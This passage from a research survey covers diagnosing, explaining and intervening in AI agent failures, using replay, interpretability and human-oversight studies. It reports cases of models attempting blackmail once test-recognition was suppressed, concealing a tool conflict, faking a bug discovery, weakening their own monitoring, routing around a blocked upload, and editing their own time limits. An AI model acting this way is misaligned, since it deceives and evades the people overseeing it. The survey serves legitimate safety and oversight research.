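A repair that works for one agent may not work for another, so repairs have to be tested by continuing the run with the model in use. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) used the same subtraction to test many possible repairs for failed runs in simulated environments. In household tasks, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a success rate 25 percentage points lower when its repairs were chosen by replaying runs with the larger Qwen2.5-14B than when they were chosen by replaying with the small model itself. The larger model sometimes succeeds without any help, so one can't tell from its replays which help the smaller one needs. In customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using a larger model's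 replays to choose repairs for another small model lowered its success rate by only 3 points, but even using the small model's own replays gained only 10 points over choosing at random.

A newer version of the same model can be an even worse substitute. After the new version had one round of further training, repairs chosen from its replays helped the old version by 55 to 60 points less than repairs chosen from the old version's own replays. If the shop has updated its model since the wrong refund, the engineer should load the old version to explain the failure, then test the repair again on the new one.

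### Why live systems are hard to restore

OpsWorld keeps its entire state in one data structure and has no outside customers. An agent in real use changes systems that belong to other people, and those systems keep changing after the run. The payment processor will not restore the shop's account to an earlier state, and other customers may have bought the stock that the agent saw.

Restoring the agent without also restoring the outside world can be dangerous. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on security problems in restoring agents, reports that agents issue tool calls after a restore that differ from the originals and can slip past checks for duplicate requests. If the engineer replayed the refund against the live payment processor, the processor could treat a slightly different request as new and refund the customer twice. A replay therefore needs a copy of the real system or a stand-in for it,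 which someone has to build and keep similar to the original.

Coding agents are easier to restore because most of their work happens inside a sandbox, but the sandbox's state includes running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if the software restores the files but leaves a program running, the program will still have in memory contents that no longer exist on disk. If the software restores the program but not the files, the program will be working on files that are newer than its memory. In the coding runs that *VERSE* (2026) studies, each replay starts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's original files and software, and the task's own tests grade the result.

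*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that a hosted model can answer the same request differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because its arithmetic depends on how many requests the provider processes together. An engineer can repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step, but she has to treat everything after it as one sample of what the agent might do.

### Replaying from a log

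A log can partly replace outside systems that nobody can restore. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a program that records every model response and tool result. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and answers their requests from the record, as long as each request matches the recorded one. At the chosen step, it stops using the record, adds a repair instruction and lets the agents continue with live models and tools.

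The log reproduces what the agents saw but not what they changed. The refund agent reads a stored "paid", although no payment exists in the test system. If the agent later looks up that payment, it will find nothing and may do something it would never have done in the original run. The method is therefore safest when the steps before the change only read data, or when the team can restore the records those steps altered another way.

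Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. Rerunning a task from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and replaying the log up to the faulty step raised this to 81%. The steps that ran live after the replay still varied. In one case, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run.

Starting the task over repaired only 6.9% of the failures, even with up to three attempts. A single change at a step that showed signs of trouble, with an instruction based on those signs, repaired 20.15%. A single change at a random step, made without that information, repaired 3.7%. The experiment did not measure separately how much the choice of step and the instruction each contributed.

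One of the accepted answers shows that a rerun can succeed without fixing the cause of the original failure. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the original attempt failed because the web pages the agents read did not contain the data. On the rerun, the system still lacked the data but correctly answered 30%, and reported that it had relied on general weather patterns.

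### Other replay methods and their rules for success

Shah's program tests a step without needing a proposed correction. It restores the state before the step, lets the same model choose again and continue to the end, and repeats this many times. If the outcome improves, the choice at that step mattered. But a new choice at step 1 also gives the agent a new chance at every later step, so early steps can look responsible when they are not. Shah therefore blames the latest step where choosing again still makes a clear difference. In the refund run, choosing again at step 3 could prevent the wrong payment, but at step 4 it could only produce another e-mail, so this rule would select step 3.

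Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes, such as using a wrong order number and skipping a confirmation. Correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so testing one step at a time assigns full blame to each. Shah's program can also divide the blame by averaging what each step contributes when other steps stay fixed or vary. In an artificial case with two equally responsible steps, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes, using simulated tools, and did not cover real tools with side effects.

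*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose up to three replacements for each step and counts the step as responsible if any replacement turns failure into success. The researchers prefer the smallest edit that works. Their method repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing. In the web and medical tasks, however, they did not run the task again after a change, but used a language model to predict whether the changed run would succeed. When they checked 30 repairs from each of these two areas by hand, the model's approvals were right 91% of the time for web tasks and 86% for medical ones. The researchers also gave the model that proposed repairs the correct answer. When they withheld it, results fell by 21 percentage points on the web questions and 6 on the medical ones.

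*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each diagnosis of a multi-agent system's failure as a hypothesis. Its software edits the plan or an instruction from one agent to another, then reruns the system from that point. If the agents carry out the change faithfully and still fail, the software rejects the hypothesis. On two sets of general assistant tasks, the software turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes. It confirmed or rejected 30% to 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided. Several different changes could often repair the same failure.

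None of these methods subtracts the success rate of the original action at the same step, so each relies on its rule for accepting a repair to screen out chance successes. The table shows how often a change with no effect would pass each rule, assuming that continuations are independent and that each has a 27.7% chance of succeeding unaided, the rate Canale and Soulis measured.

| Rule for accepting a repair | Chance that a useless change passes |
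|---|---|
| One replay, which succeeds | 28% |
| At least one success in three tries (CausalFlow) | 62% |
| At least two successes in three replays (DoVer) | 19% |
| A success that a second replay confirms (VERSE) | 8% |

The true rates in these methods' tasks will differ, and may be far lower in programming tasks, where the same code gives the same result. But the rules are also a poor way to choose among changes that do help. Liao and Liang applied the rules from CausalFlow and DoVer, and a similar rule, to the same sets of possible repairs. The repairs these rules accepted were 23 to 58 points worse than those found by ranking every candidate on its gain over the original action. An engineer with room for ten replays would usually do better to use half of them on the agent's original action than to try ten different corrections once each.

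## Looking for the cause inside the model

Replaying the wrong refund can show that a different choice at step 3 would have prevented the loss, but not why the agent chose order 7713. Before issuing the refund, the agent wrote only that the order had arrived within 30 days and so qualified.

At least three different causes could have produced that same record. The agent may have overlooked that the complaint was about a kettle and taken the first order on the list. It may have misread the refund policy as covering anything delivered in the past 30 days. Or it may have preferred the larger refund because its training rewarded high customer ratings.

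Some researchers look for the cause in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. These numbers encode information the model has computed so far from the text. Only someone who runs the model can record them, so a company that rents access to a model depends on the developer to record them.

### Training a probe on tool decisions

Anthropic's chat screening already relies on a probe, and researchers have also trained probes on agents' tool decisions. To build a linear probe, they collect activations from many steps, label each step with the correct answer to one question, and fit a weight for each number:

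p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent's next step requires a tool. They took recorded runs from an Nvidia dataset and cut each one off just before an action. They then ran the text through two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. Each example's label came from the correct next action in the dataset.

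The probe was right on 75.3% of new steps with GPT-OSS and 71.4% with Gemma. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 51% of the time. Tatsat and Shater also let GPT-OSS make its own decisions in 760 test runs. It called no tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these 343 omissions. Such a warning could help if the refund agent were about to pay without opening the order details.

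But the probe had also raised false alarms on 23% of the steps that needed no tool. If that rate holds in the test runs, the probe would give about 200 false warnings along with the 258 real ones, a precision of about 56%.

The probe may recognise the kinds of request that usually call for a tool, so a flag does not establish that the model "knew" it needed one. Tatsat and Shater trained the probe on what the task required, and it flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool, almost the same share as among the steps where the model skipped the tool it needed. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

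A second probe estimated whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk. Its accuracy on GPT-OSS was 90.3%, but 89% of the calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been nearly as accurate. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. On another benchmark, without retraining, its predictions matched the labels less than half the time, and in one run it rated a look-up of account information as high-risk. The probe that predicted whether a tool was needed did much better on that benchmark, matching the labels on 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma.

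### Breaking activations into features

Tatsat and Shater's main probes use the output of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers train it to rebuild the original activation from those features, then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, while a single number in the raw activation rarely does.

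This step made the probes less accurate. Probes trained on raw activations were right about tool need 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. But the step lets an engineer see which features contributed to a warning.

In this experiment, the features most associated with tool need in GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". These labels describe the subject of a request, which adds to the suspicion that the probe recognises requests that usually need a tool. An engineer who found these features active in the refund run would learn little about why the agent picked order 7713.

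Tatsat and Shater also set the leading features to zero and ran the probe again. With GPT-OSS, setting ten features to zero changed the probe's answer on four of ten steps. With Gemma, setting 200 to zero changed it on one of ten. As they acknowledge, this tests what the probe relies on. The agent never acted on the altered activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether those features influence its tool calls.

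### Putting activations into words

A probe tests for something that someone chose in advance. An engineer who doesn't know what went wrong needs a method that can reveal explanations she hasn't thought of.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a decoder for this purpose at Anthropic. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs describing it. The other receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to reduce the average error:

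L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V(h) is the written description and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from it. If the description leaves out something important, the error grows. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true statements. The descriptions often contain invented details, such as the name of a historical work that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read. A diagnosis usually depends on claims about what the model believed or intended, which nobody can check against the text.

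Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in an activation affects the model's final layer at the same token and at later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J, then by the matrix the model uses to select its next word, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

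One of their examples shows how the lens can help distinguish information a model overlooked from information it rejected. A tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model's reply ignored them and reported other, invented news. While the model was reading the results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it had taken them for a prompt injection. Someone who read only the trace might conclude that the model had missed the results.

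A similar reading of the refund run might show whether the model registered the kettle at all, but it would be harder to learn what the model did with that information. The lens produces a list of separate words without showing how they relate, so "kettle" and "refund" could both appear even if the model had not connected the kettle to order 7731. If "kettle" did not appear, that would be only weak evidence that the model had overlooked it, because Gurnee and colleagues found that models handle much routine processing in ways the lens does not pick up. Some of the lists also make no sense to a human reader.

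### Changing an activation to test a cause

A word that the lens shows just before an action may have played no part in causing it. To test whether it did, an engineer changes the activation, lets the model continue and compares the outcome with that of unaltered runs. This resembles counterfactual replay, except that the engineer changes the model's activation instead of the agent's action.

Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulation where an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions in the activations that corresponded to about 30 such words. After this change, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it called the situation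 a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused in most of the altered runs, citing ethical reasons.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their decoder to distinguish a misread instruction from a competing aim. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the same token. After this change, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

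The random change serves as a control, just as replaying the agent's original action does, because any disturbance might alter the answer. The result is decent evidence that the model had understood the request and was following the reward. Such edits are imprecise, though. A similar edit meant to change the rhyme a model had planned for a poem worked only about half the time.

### Two failures that Anthropic explained from the inside

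Developers have started to use these methods on models they intend to release. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and a decoder that answers questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two investigations from the same period that found explanations for unwanted behaviour.

In the first investigation, automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The trace did not show whether the model had overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or concealed it.

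The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer. To check this, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, before the tool ran. The graph also showed that both the tool's answer and the model's own contributed to the reply, but the model's own contributed more.

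Both methods trace 491 to the same source, but they explain the model's silence less well. The decoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take to mean that the model registered the conflict without having planned to deceive. In what appears to be the same test, Gurnee and colleagues' lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything and "secret" right after the wrong result. They attribute "hiding" to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. Rerunning the test without that instruction would be a simple way to measure its effect.

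The other failure occurred naturally in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The decoder's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and often before the message contained any plausible hint of it. In one case, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the message and still got a reply in Russian.

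The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real language was not English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some of its training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This strongly supports their explanation, because they had predicted the examples before seeing them. A still stronger test would be to train the model without those examples and check whether the problem disappears.

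The rigged tool was part of a test, and the language switching happened in conversations with a model still in training, so neither case involved an agent working for customers. OpenAI has the same kind of access to its own models. But according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

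### From a single output to a whole run

Zhu and colleagues argue that most methods for explaining models suit agents poorly, because researchers designed them for a model that turns one input into one output, while an agent's behaviour also depends on stored memory and on what its tools return. They propose building explanation into every stage, from how an agent forms its goals to how someone evaluates the outcome, but they do not test whether this would work.

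When an agent has memory, the cause of an error can lie in an earlier run. Suppose the refund agent had saved a note a week earlier that wrongly linked this customer's complaints to order 7713. Activations from step 3 might show that the agent relied on the note, but not why it had written the note. To find that out, the engineer would have to examine the earlier run. If she didn't save that run's activations, she can recompute them by running the same model over the same text, which requires the complete trace and the old model version.

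*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the argument. It tests SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. On an ordinary classification task, the methods ranked the inputs consistently, with a correlation of 0.86. On agent runs, the methods could show which broad qualities, such as correct tool use, were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

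A language model that checked each full trace against a list of requirements did better at this. It found, for example, that failed runs were 2.7 times as likely as successful ones to contain an inconsistency in how the agent kept track of the task's state. Chaduvula and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders or decoders, so their results provide little evidence about those newer methods.

Those methods can follow a run to some extent. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens along a coding session in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In the lens's output, the word "panic" appeared when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model wrote anything about deception.

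However, the decoder writes a separate description for every token, so the amount of text is a problem. At 150 words per description, a run of 20,000 tokens would produce three million words. An engineer would have to concentrate on the tokens around the suspected step, so she would still depend on having found the right step, and current tools often identify the wrong one.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) describes how explanations might lead to corrections, in what it calls "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system". An expert in some field would ask why a model gave an answer. The system would turn the question into hypotheses about the model's internals, test them, find the responsible components and explain the result in the expert's terms. If the expert spotted an error, the system would edit the model, then check that the edit worked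 and did no damage elsewhere.

The agenda's test of a good explanation, whether it helps an expert catch a mistake, is sensible. For the refund agent, a good explanation would let a clerk see that the agent had never connected the complaint to the kettle. The plan to make corrections permanent is riskier. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the system steers the model's diagnosis away from a lung infection and towards jet lag. The same symptoms can indicate a blood clot in the lungs, so a permanent correction from a confident but mistaken expert could make the model worse for every later patient.

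### When experiments on behaviour are enough

Many repairs don't require looking inside the model. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) observes that a controlled rerun directly tests the effect of changing a suspected cause, while statistical patterns across runs show only that the cause is plausible.

The shop could distinguish between the three explanations for the wrong refund this way. It would run the kettle complaint many times on a copy of its systems, changing one thing at a time, and count the wrong refunds after each change.

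| Change | If the agent overlooked the kettle | If it misread the policy | If it prefers large refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add product names to the order list | Fewer wrong refunds | Little change | Little change |
| State that a refund covers only the damaged item | Little change | Fewer wrong refunds | Little change |
| Swap the prices of the kettle and the coffee machine | Little change | Little change | Fewer wrong refunds |

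Real results would be messier. For example, a clearer policy might also prompt the agent to reread the complaint, which would reduce oversights too. If the agent makes the mistake only one time in ten, each version needs at least a few dozen runs. But the shop could do all of this with a rented model. If adding product names nearly eliminated the wrong refunds, the shop would have a fix without needing to know what had happened in the activations.

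Experiments on behaviour are least convincing when an agent may be pursuing an aim of its own and can recognise a test. In the blackmail simulation, the model behaved well in all 180 runs, but it misbehaved in 7% of runs once the researchers had removed its recognition of the test. The price swap has the same weakness if the refund agent can tell the shop's copy from the real system.

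## Intervening before the harm is done

How a clerk overseeing the agent should prevent the $400 refund depends on how much she knows. If she only finds the amount odd, she can warn the agent or hold the payment. She needs to know that the kettle is order 7731 to correct the refund call herself.

The table lists seven interventions, ordered roughly by how much control they take away from the agent.

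| Intervention | What the overseer must know | When it must happen | Cost of a mistaken use | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | That something looks wrong | Before the agent's next decision | A few wasted steps, or a good plan abandoned | The agent carries on as before |
| Ask a person | Which actions need human judgment | Before the action, while the agent waits | A delay and some of the person's attention | The person approves test cases that are plainly wrong |
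| Replace one action | The correct action in full | Before the original action runs | A harmful action of the overseer's own | The records are wrong although the agent's choice was right |
| Narrow permissions | Which kind of action is risky | Before the agent next uses the permission | Legitimate work blocked | The agent gets the same result another way |
| Pause the run | That waiting is safer than continuing | Before the next risky action | A delay | The agent resumes with outdated information |
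| Stop the run | That the run isn't worth finishing, and what is half done | Before the next risky action | Lost work and unfinished changes | Records contradict each other |
| Undo | Everything the run changed and how to reverse it | Before anyone relies on the change | Correct work reversed | Some effects remain, or happen twice |

### Warning, asking and replacing

A warning to the refund agent could be as short as "The complaint is about a kettle. Check that order 7713 is a kettle." The overseer can send it on a suspicion alone, and the agent still makes the decision.

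The effect of a warning can wear off, though. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how long agents followed advice given once, at the start of a new attempt at a task they had failed. In 173 such attempts, 99% of the agents complied at first. By the fifth tool call, 71% had not yet broken any of the advice, and from the thirteenth call onwards that share was below half. A refund run ends before this matters much, but an agent that works for hours probably needs the warning again at the step where it applies.

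Asking a person works only if the request contains what she needs to decide. "Refund order 7713, $400?" would probably get a yes, because it doesn't mention a coffee machine. A better request would show the complaint beside the product name. It could also show whether the shop could get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends including this kind of information. The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a payment, the safe default is to keep waiting.

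Asking a person to approve a whole plan once interrupts them less than asking them to approve every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products and research systems that use each approach. Plan approval would not have caught the coffee machine mistake, because the agent's plan to find the order, check the policy, pay and tell the customer was correct. The mistake appeared only when the agent filled in the order number.

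Of these three options, replacing the action requires the overseer to know the most. Canale and Soulis's live supervisors, which could replace one action per run, recognised nearly all the failing runs but rescued fewer than half of them. A mistaken replacement can also be worse than a mistaken refusal, because the overseer itself then takes a wrong action, such as making the wrong payment. The trace should show who chose the new action. Otherwise, an engineer may later look for the agent's reasons for an action it didn't choose.

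### Narrowing permissions, pausing and stopping

A refund limit of $100 would block the $400 payment whatever the cause of the mistake. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial, and that they can do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions. The refund agent might split the payment into four of $100, so the limit needs to apply to the total refunded to each customer.

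Anthropic describes a similar workaround by one of its own staff's agents. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the company's monitor blocked it. Limits also have to be kept where the agent can't edit them. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes how Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research, ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to extend it by changing the code.

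Pausing the agent keeps the run intact while someone investigates, but the shop's records may change during the pause. The customer might write again, or a colleague might refund the kettle. When the agent resumes, it should repeat any look-up that its next action depends on.

Many current tools can only let an agent run or shut it down. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu et al., 2026) states that network management has no standard protocol for suspending an agent's task or returning to a safe state afterwards. Operators instead end the agent's program, revoke its access keys or block its network traffic. Ending the program stops every kind of action at once and saves no state to resume from. Some agent frameworks, such as LangGraph, can pause a run, wait for a person's guidance and continue, but an authority outside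 the framework has no standard way to trigger this.

Wu et al. want a range of responses, from gently redirecting an agent to restricting its scope, suspending it, rolling back its work and shutting it down. Their document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The task force has not adopted the draft, which expires in January 2027. The authors are arguing for new standards work, so they have a reason to emphasise what is missing. Still, the draft is reasonable evidence that a company running agents from several vendors can't expect one pause command to work on all of them.

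Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also cause harm. Suppose the customer wants a new kettle instead of a refund. The agent marks the old order as replaced, reserves a kettle, books a courier and e-mails her. If a clerk halts the run after the first step, the shop's records will show a replacement that nobody is going to send. The order no longer looks open, so no routine check will flag it, and the shop will find out when the customer complains again.

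One way to avoid this is to let the agent finish the group of steps before the stop takes effect. Another is to have the software hold all the changes and apply them together, as databases routinely do. That doesn't cover the courier and the mail server, which are outside the shop's database. For those steps, the software needs to record what has finished, and a person or program then has to complete the rest or reverse what was done. But if the agent is sending customer data to strangers, the clerk should stop it at once and sort out the records later.

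### Automatic intervention in two experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their monitor for coding agents on SWE-agent, a program that has a language model repair bugs in real software. When the agent gets stuck in a loop or skips a stage such as testing, the monitor deletes the latest step from the agent's history and sends a short message about the problem. When the agent stays in one stage for too long, for example by reading code for five steps without editing anything, the monitor only adds advice, because it can't identify which step was at fault.

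The researchers started with tasks on which the agent had already behaved badly, ran each three more times and kept the 86 where the problem came back at least twice. Without the monitor, every one of these runs contained a loop.

| Model | Tasks | Runs with loops, monitored | Average steps, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 5.9% | 38 → 27 | 11.8% → 35.3% |
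| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 0% | 41 → 28 | 8.7% → 21.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 8.9% | 100 → 40 | 10.9% → 17.8% |

The monitor cut loops by 91% to 100%. Part of that drop probably comes from how loops were counted, since the monitor deletes looping steps from the same record the researchers search for loops. The share of tasks solved is a better measure of whether the intervention helped, and it rose by 7 to 24 percentage points, or about ten tasks in total.

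Even this gain may be overstated. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all of the two or three runs that showed the problem, while the monitored agent seems to have needed only one success. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time would solve it twice in a row only 9% of the time. The counting rule could produce a gap of this size even if the monitor did not improve the success rate. The shorter runs are still a benefit. None of the 86 tasks involved Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in the wider study, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the monitor would help a better agent.

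Zhao and colleagues' AgentTether system combines diagnosis with live supervision. After a failed run, it finds where the run went wrong and gives the agent advice for another attempt. During that attempt, it watches for loops, drift from the goal, unexpected destructive actions and forgotten corrections.

Most of the effort in designing AgentTether went into deciding when it should leave the agent alone. It intervenes only when it has detected a specific problem that relates to its current advice or its record of earlier repairs. It spaces out its interventions, limits their number and does not keep repeating the same reminder. It is designed to use the mildest intervention, a note attached to a tool's result, in preference to a new message that sends the agent back to work. Once the agent has made all the expected corrections, AgentTether stops intervening. After an expected change to the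 records, it intervenes only to break a loop.

The test used 261 retail, airline and banking tasks from τ-bench. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.7-max, failed 123 of them on the first attempt and then had up to three more attempts.

| Help during the new attempts | Failed tasks repaired, of 123 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 43% |
| Told only how the last attempt failed the grading | 48 | 39% |
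| Diagnosis and advice | 74 | 60% |
| Diagnosis, advice and live intervention | 85 | 69% |

Nearly all the benefit of intervening live came in banking, where the tasks are long and the rules are strict. Live intervention repaired 13 banking tasks that diagnosis and advice alone did not, but failed to repair three that they did (p = 0.021). In retail and airline tasks combined, it helped with three and hurt two.

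AgentTether intervened an average of 11 times per task in the 13 banking tasks where it helped, and 29 times in the three where it hurt. Zhao and colleagues found that when warnings kept appearing around an action the agent needed to take, the agent sometimes made a new plan instead of taking it. Three tasks is a small sample, and a task that is going badly will also trigger more warnings, so some of the extra interventions may be a result of the agent's difficulties rather than their cause.

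A shop could not expect the same repair rate. In the benchmark, a grading program identified the failed runs for AgentTether, and every new attempt started from clean records. In the shop, perhaps nobody knows that the refund was wrong, and the $400 is gone before the second attempt starts.

Both experiments selected runs that had already gone wrong, so they provide little evidence about how much intervention harms runs that are going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) measured this harm by running the same tasks with and without intervention. In one comparison, intervening rescued seven runs that would have failed and ruined 11 that would have succeeded. Much of the damage occurred when the agent would have finished correctly within about a step, and waiting for a minimum number of steps before intervening recovered 2 to 3 percentage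 points.

The trade-off is simple to calculate. Let p be the share of interrupted runs that were going to fail, r the chance that an intervention rescues such a run, and d the chance that it spoils a sound one. Intervening raises the number of successes if

p × r > (1 − p) × d.

In one of the paper's settings, intervention was worthwhile only when the agent failed more than 74% of the time. A model called GLM failed 85% of the time, and intervening either helped it or made no difference.

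When a monitor decides which runs to interrupt, p is the monitor's precision. In the deployment assumed earlier, a single check had a precision of 1.5%. If an intervention rescues 40% of failing runs, it may spoil no more than 0.6% of the sound runs it interrupts. Adding the second check raises precision to 22% and this limit to 11%. An imprecise monitor should therefore trigger only very mild responses, such as a short delay, unless a failure is far worse than a spoiled run.

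### How people oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most gave it small tasks and checked the result afterwards, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

Correcting a running agent did not work well for them. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track even when given the right information, and so would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting is sensible when the agent has only edited files in a project, but it would be a poor choice for the refund agent, which might already have issued a refund.

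Some of the developers put more effort in before the run, by listing commands the agent must never use, agreeing a plan with it or writing part of the code themselves. After the run, several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, although the two can differ.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so practice may well have changed. But the participants were experienced users in well-resourced companies, so a clerk supervising refunds between other duties would probably watch even less closely.

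In a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button, for example, doesn't help much if the user can't tell when to press it. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on the kind of work it does.

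In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

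Another task required sorting leg movements into steps and pauses. As a quick check, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something went wrong earlier. However, the plot could look normal even if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

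A comparable check for the shop would show the product name from the complaint next to the one on the order. A clerk can compare two names in a second or two but could not read a whole trace while a customer waits. The laboratory team reviewed its agents after they had finished, so the fieldwork is better evidence of how people miss mistakes than of how quickly they can step in.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice doing the work, loses track of the current situation and is then poorly prepared for the rare case that needs her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building in points where the overseer has to stop and think, rotating people between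 duties, and having them regularly practice the underlying skill.

Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people writing with chatbots, so we don't know how fast the decline happens with agents. Passi is also an author of the developer study and the laboratory report, so the three works don't independently confirm each other.

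### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. The company calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are inattentive, because the rate doesn't depend on which requests they refuse. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, which is more than the real users do. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would approve 97%, and about three times in four would approve all ten dangerous ones.

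The gap between plans and single requests is also ambiguous. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a reasonable plan because they prefer another approach. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, few testers refused them. This is much better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew that every planted command was dangerous.

Users can also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those where its monitor decided whether to allow them. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work,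 and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

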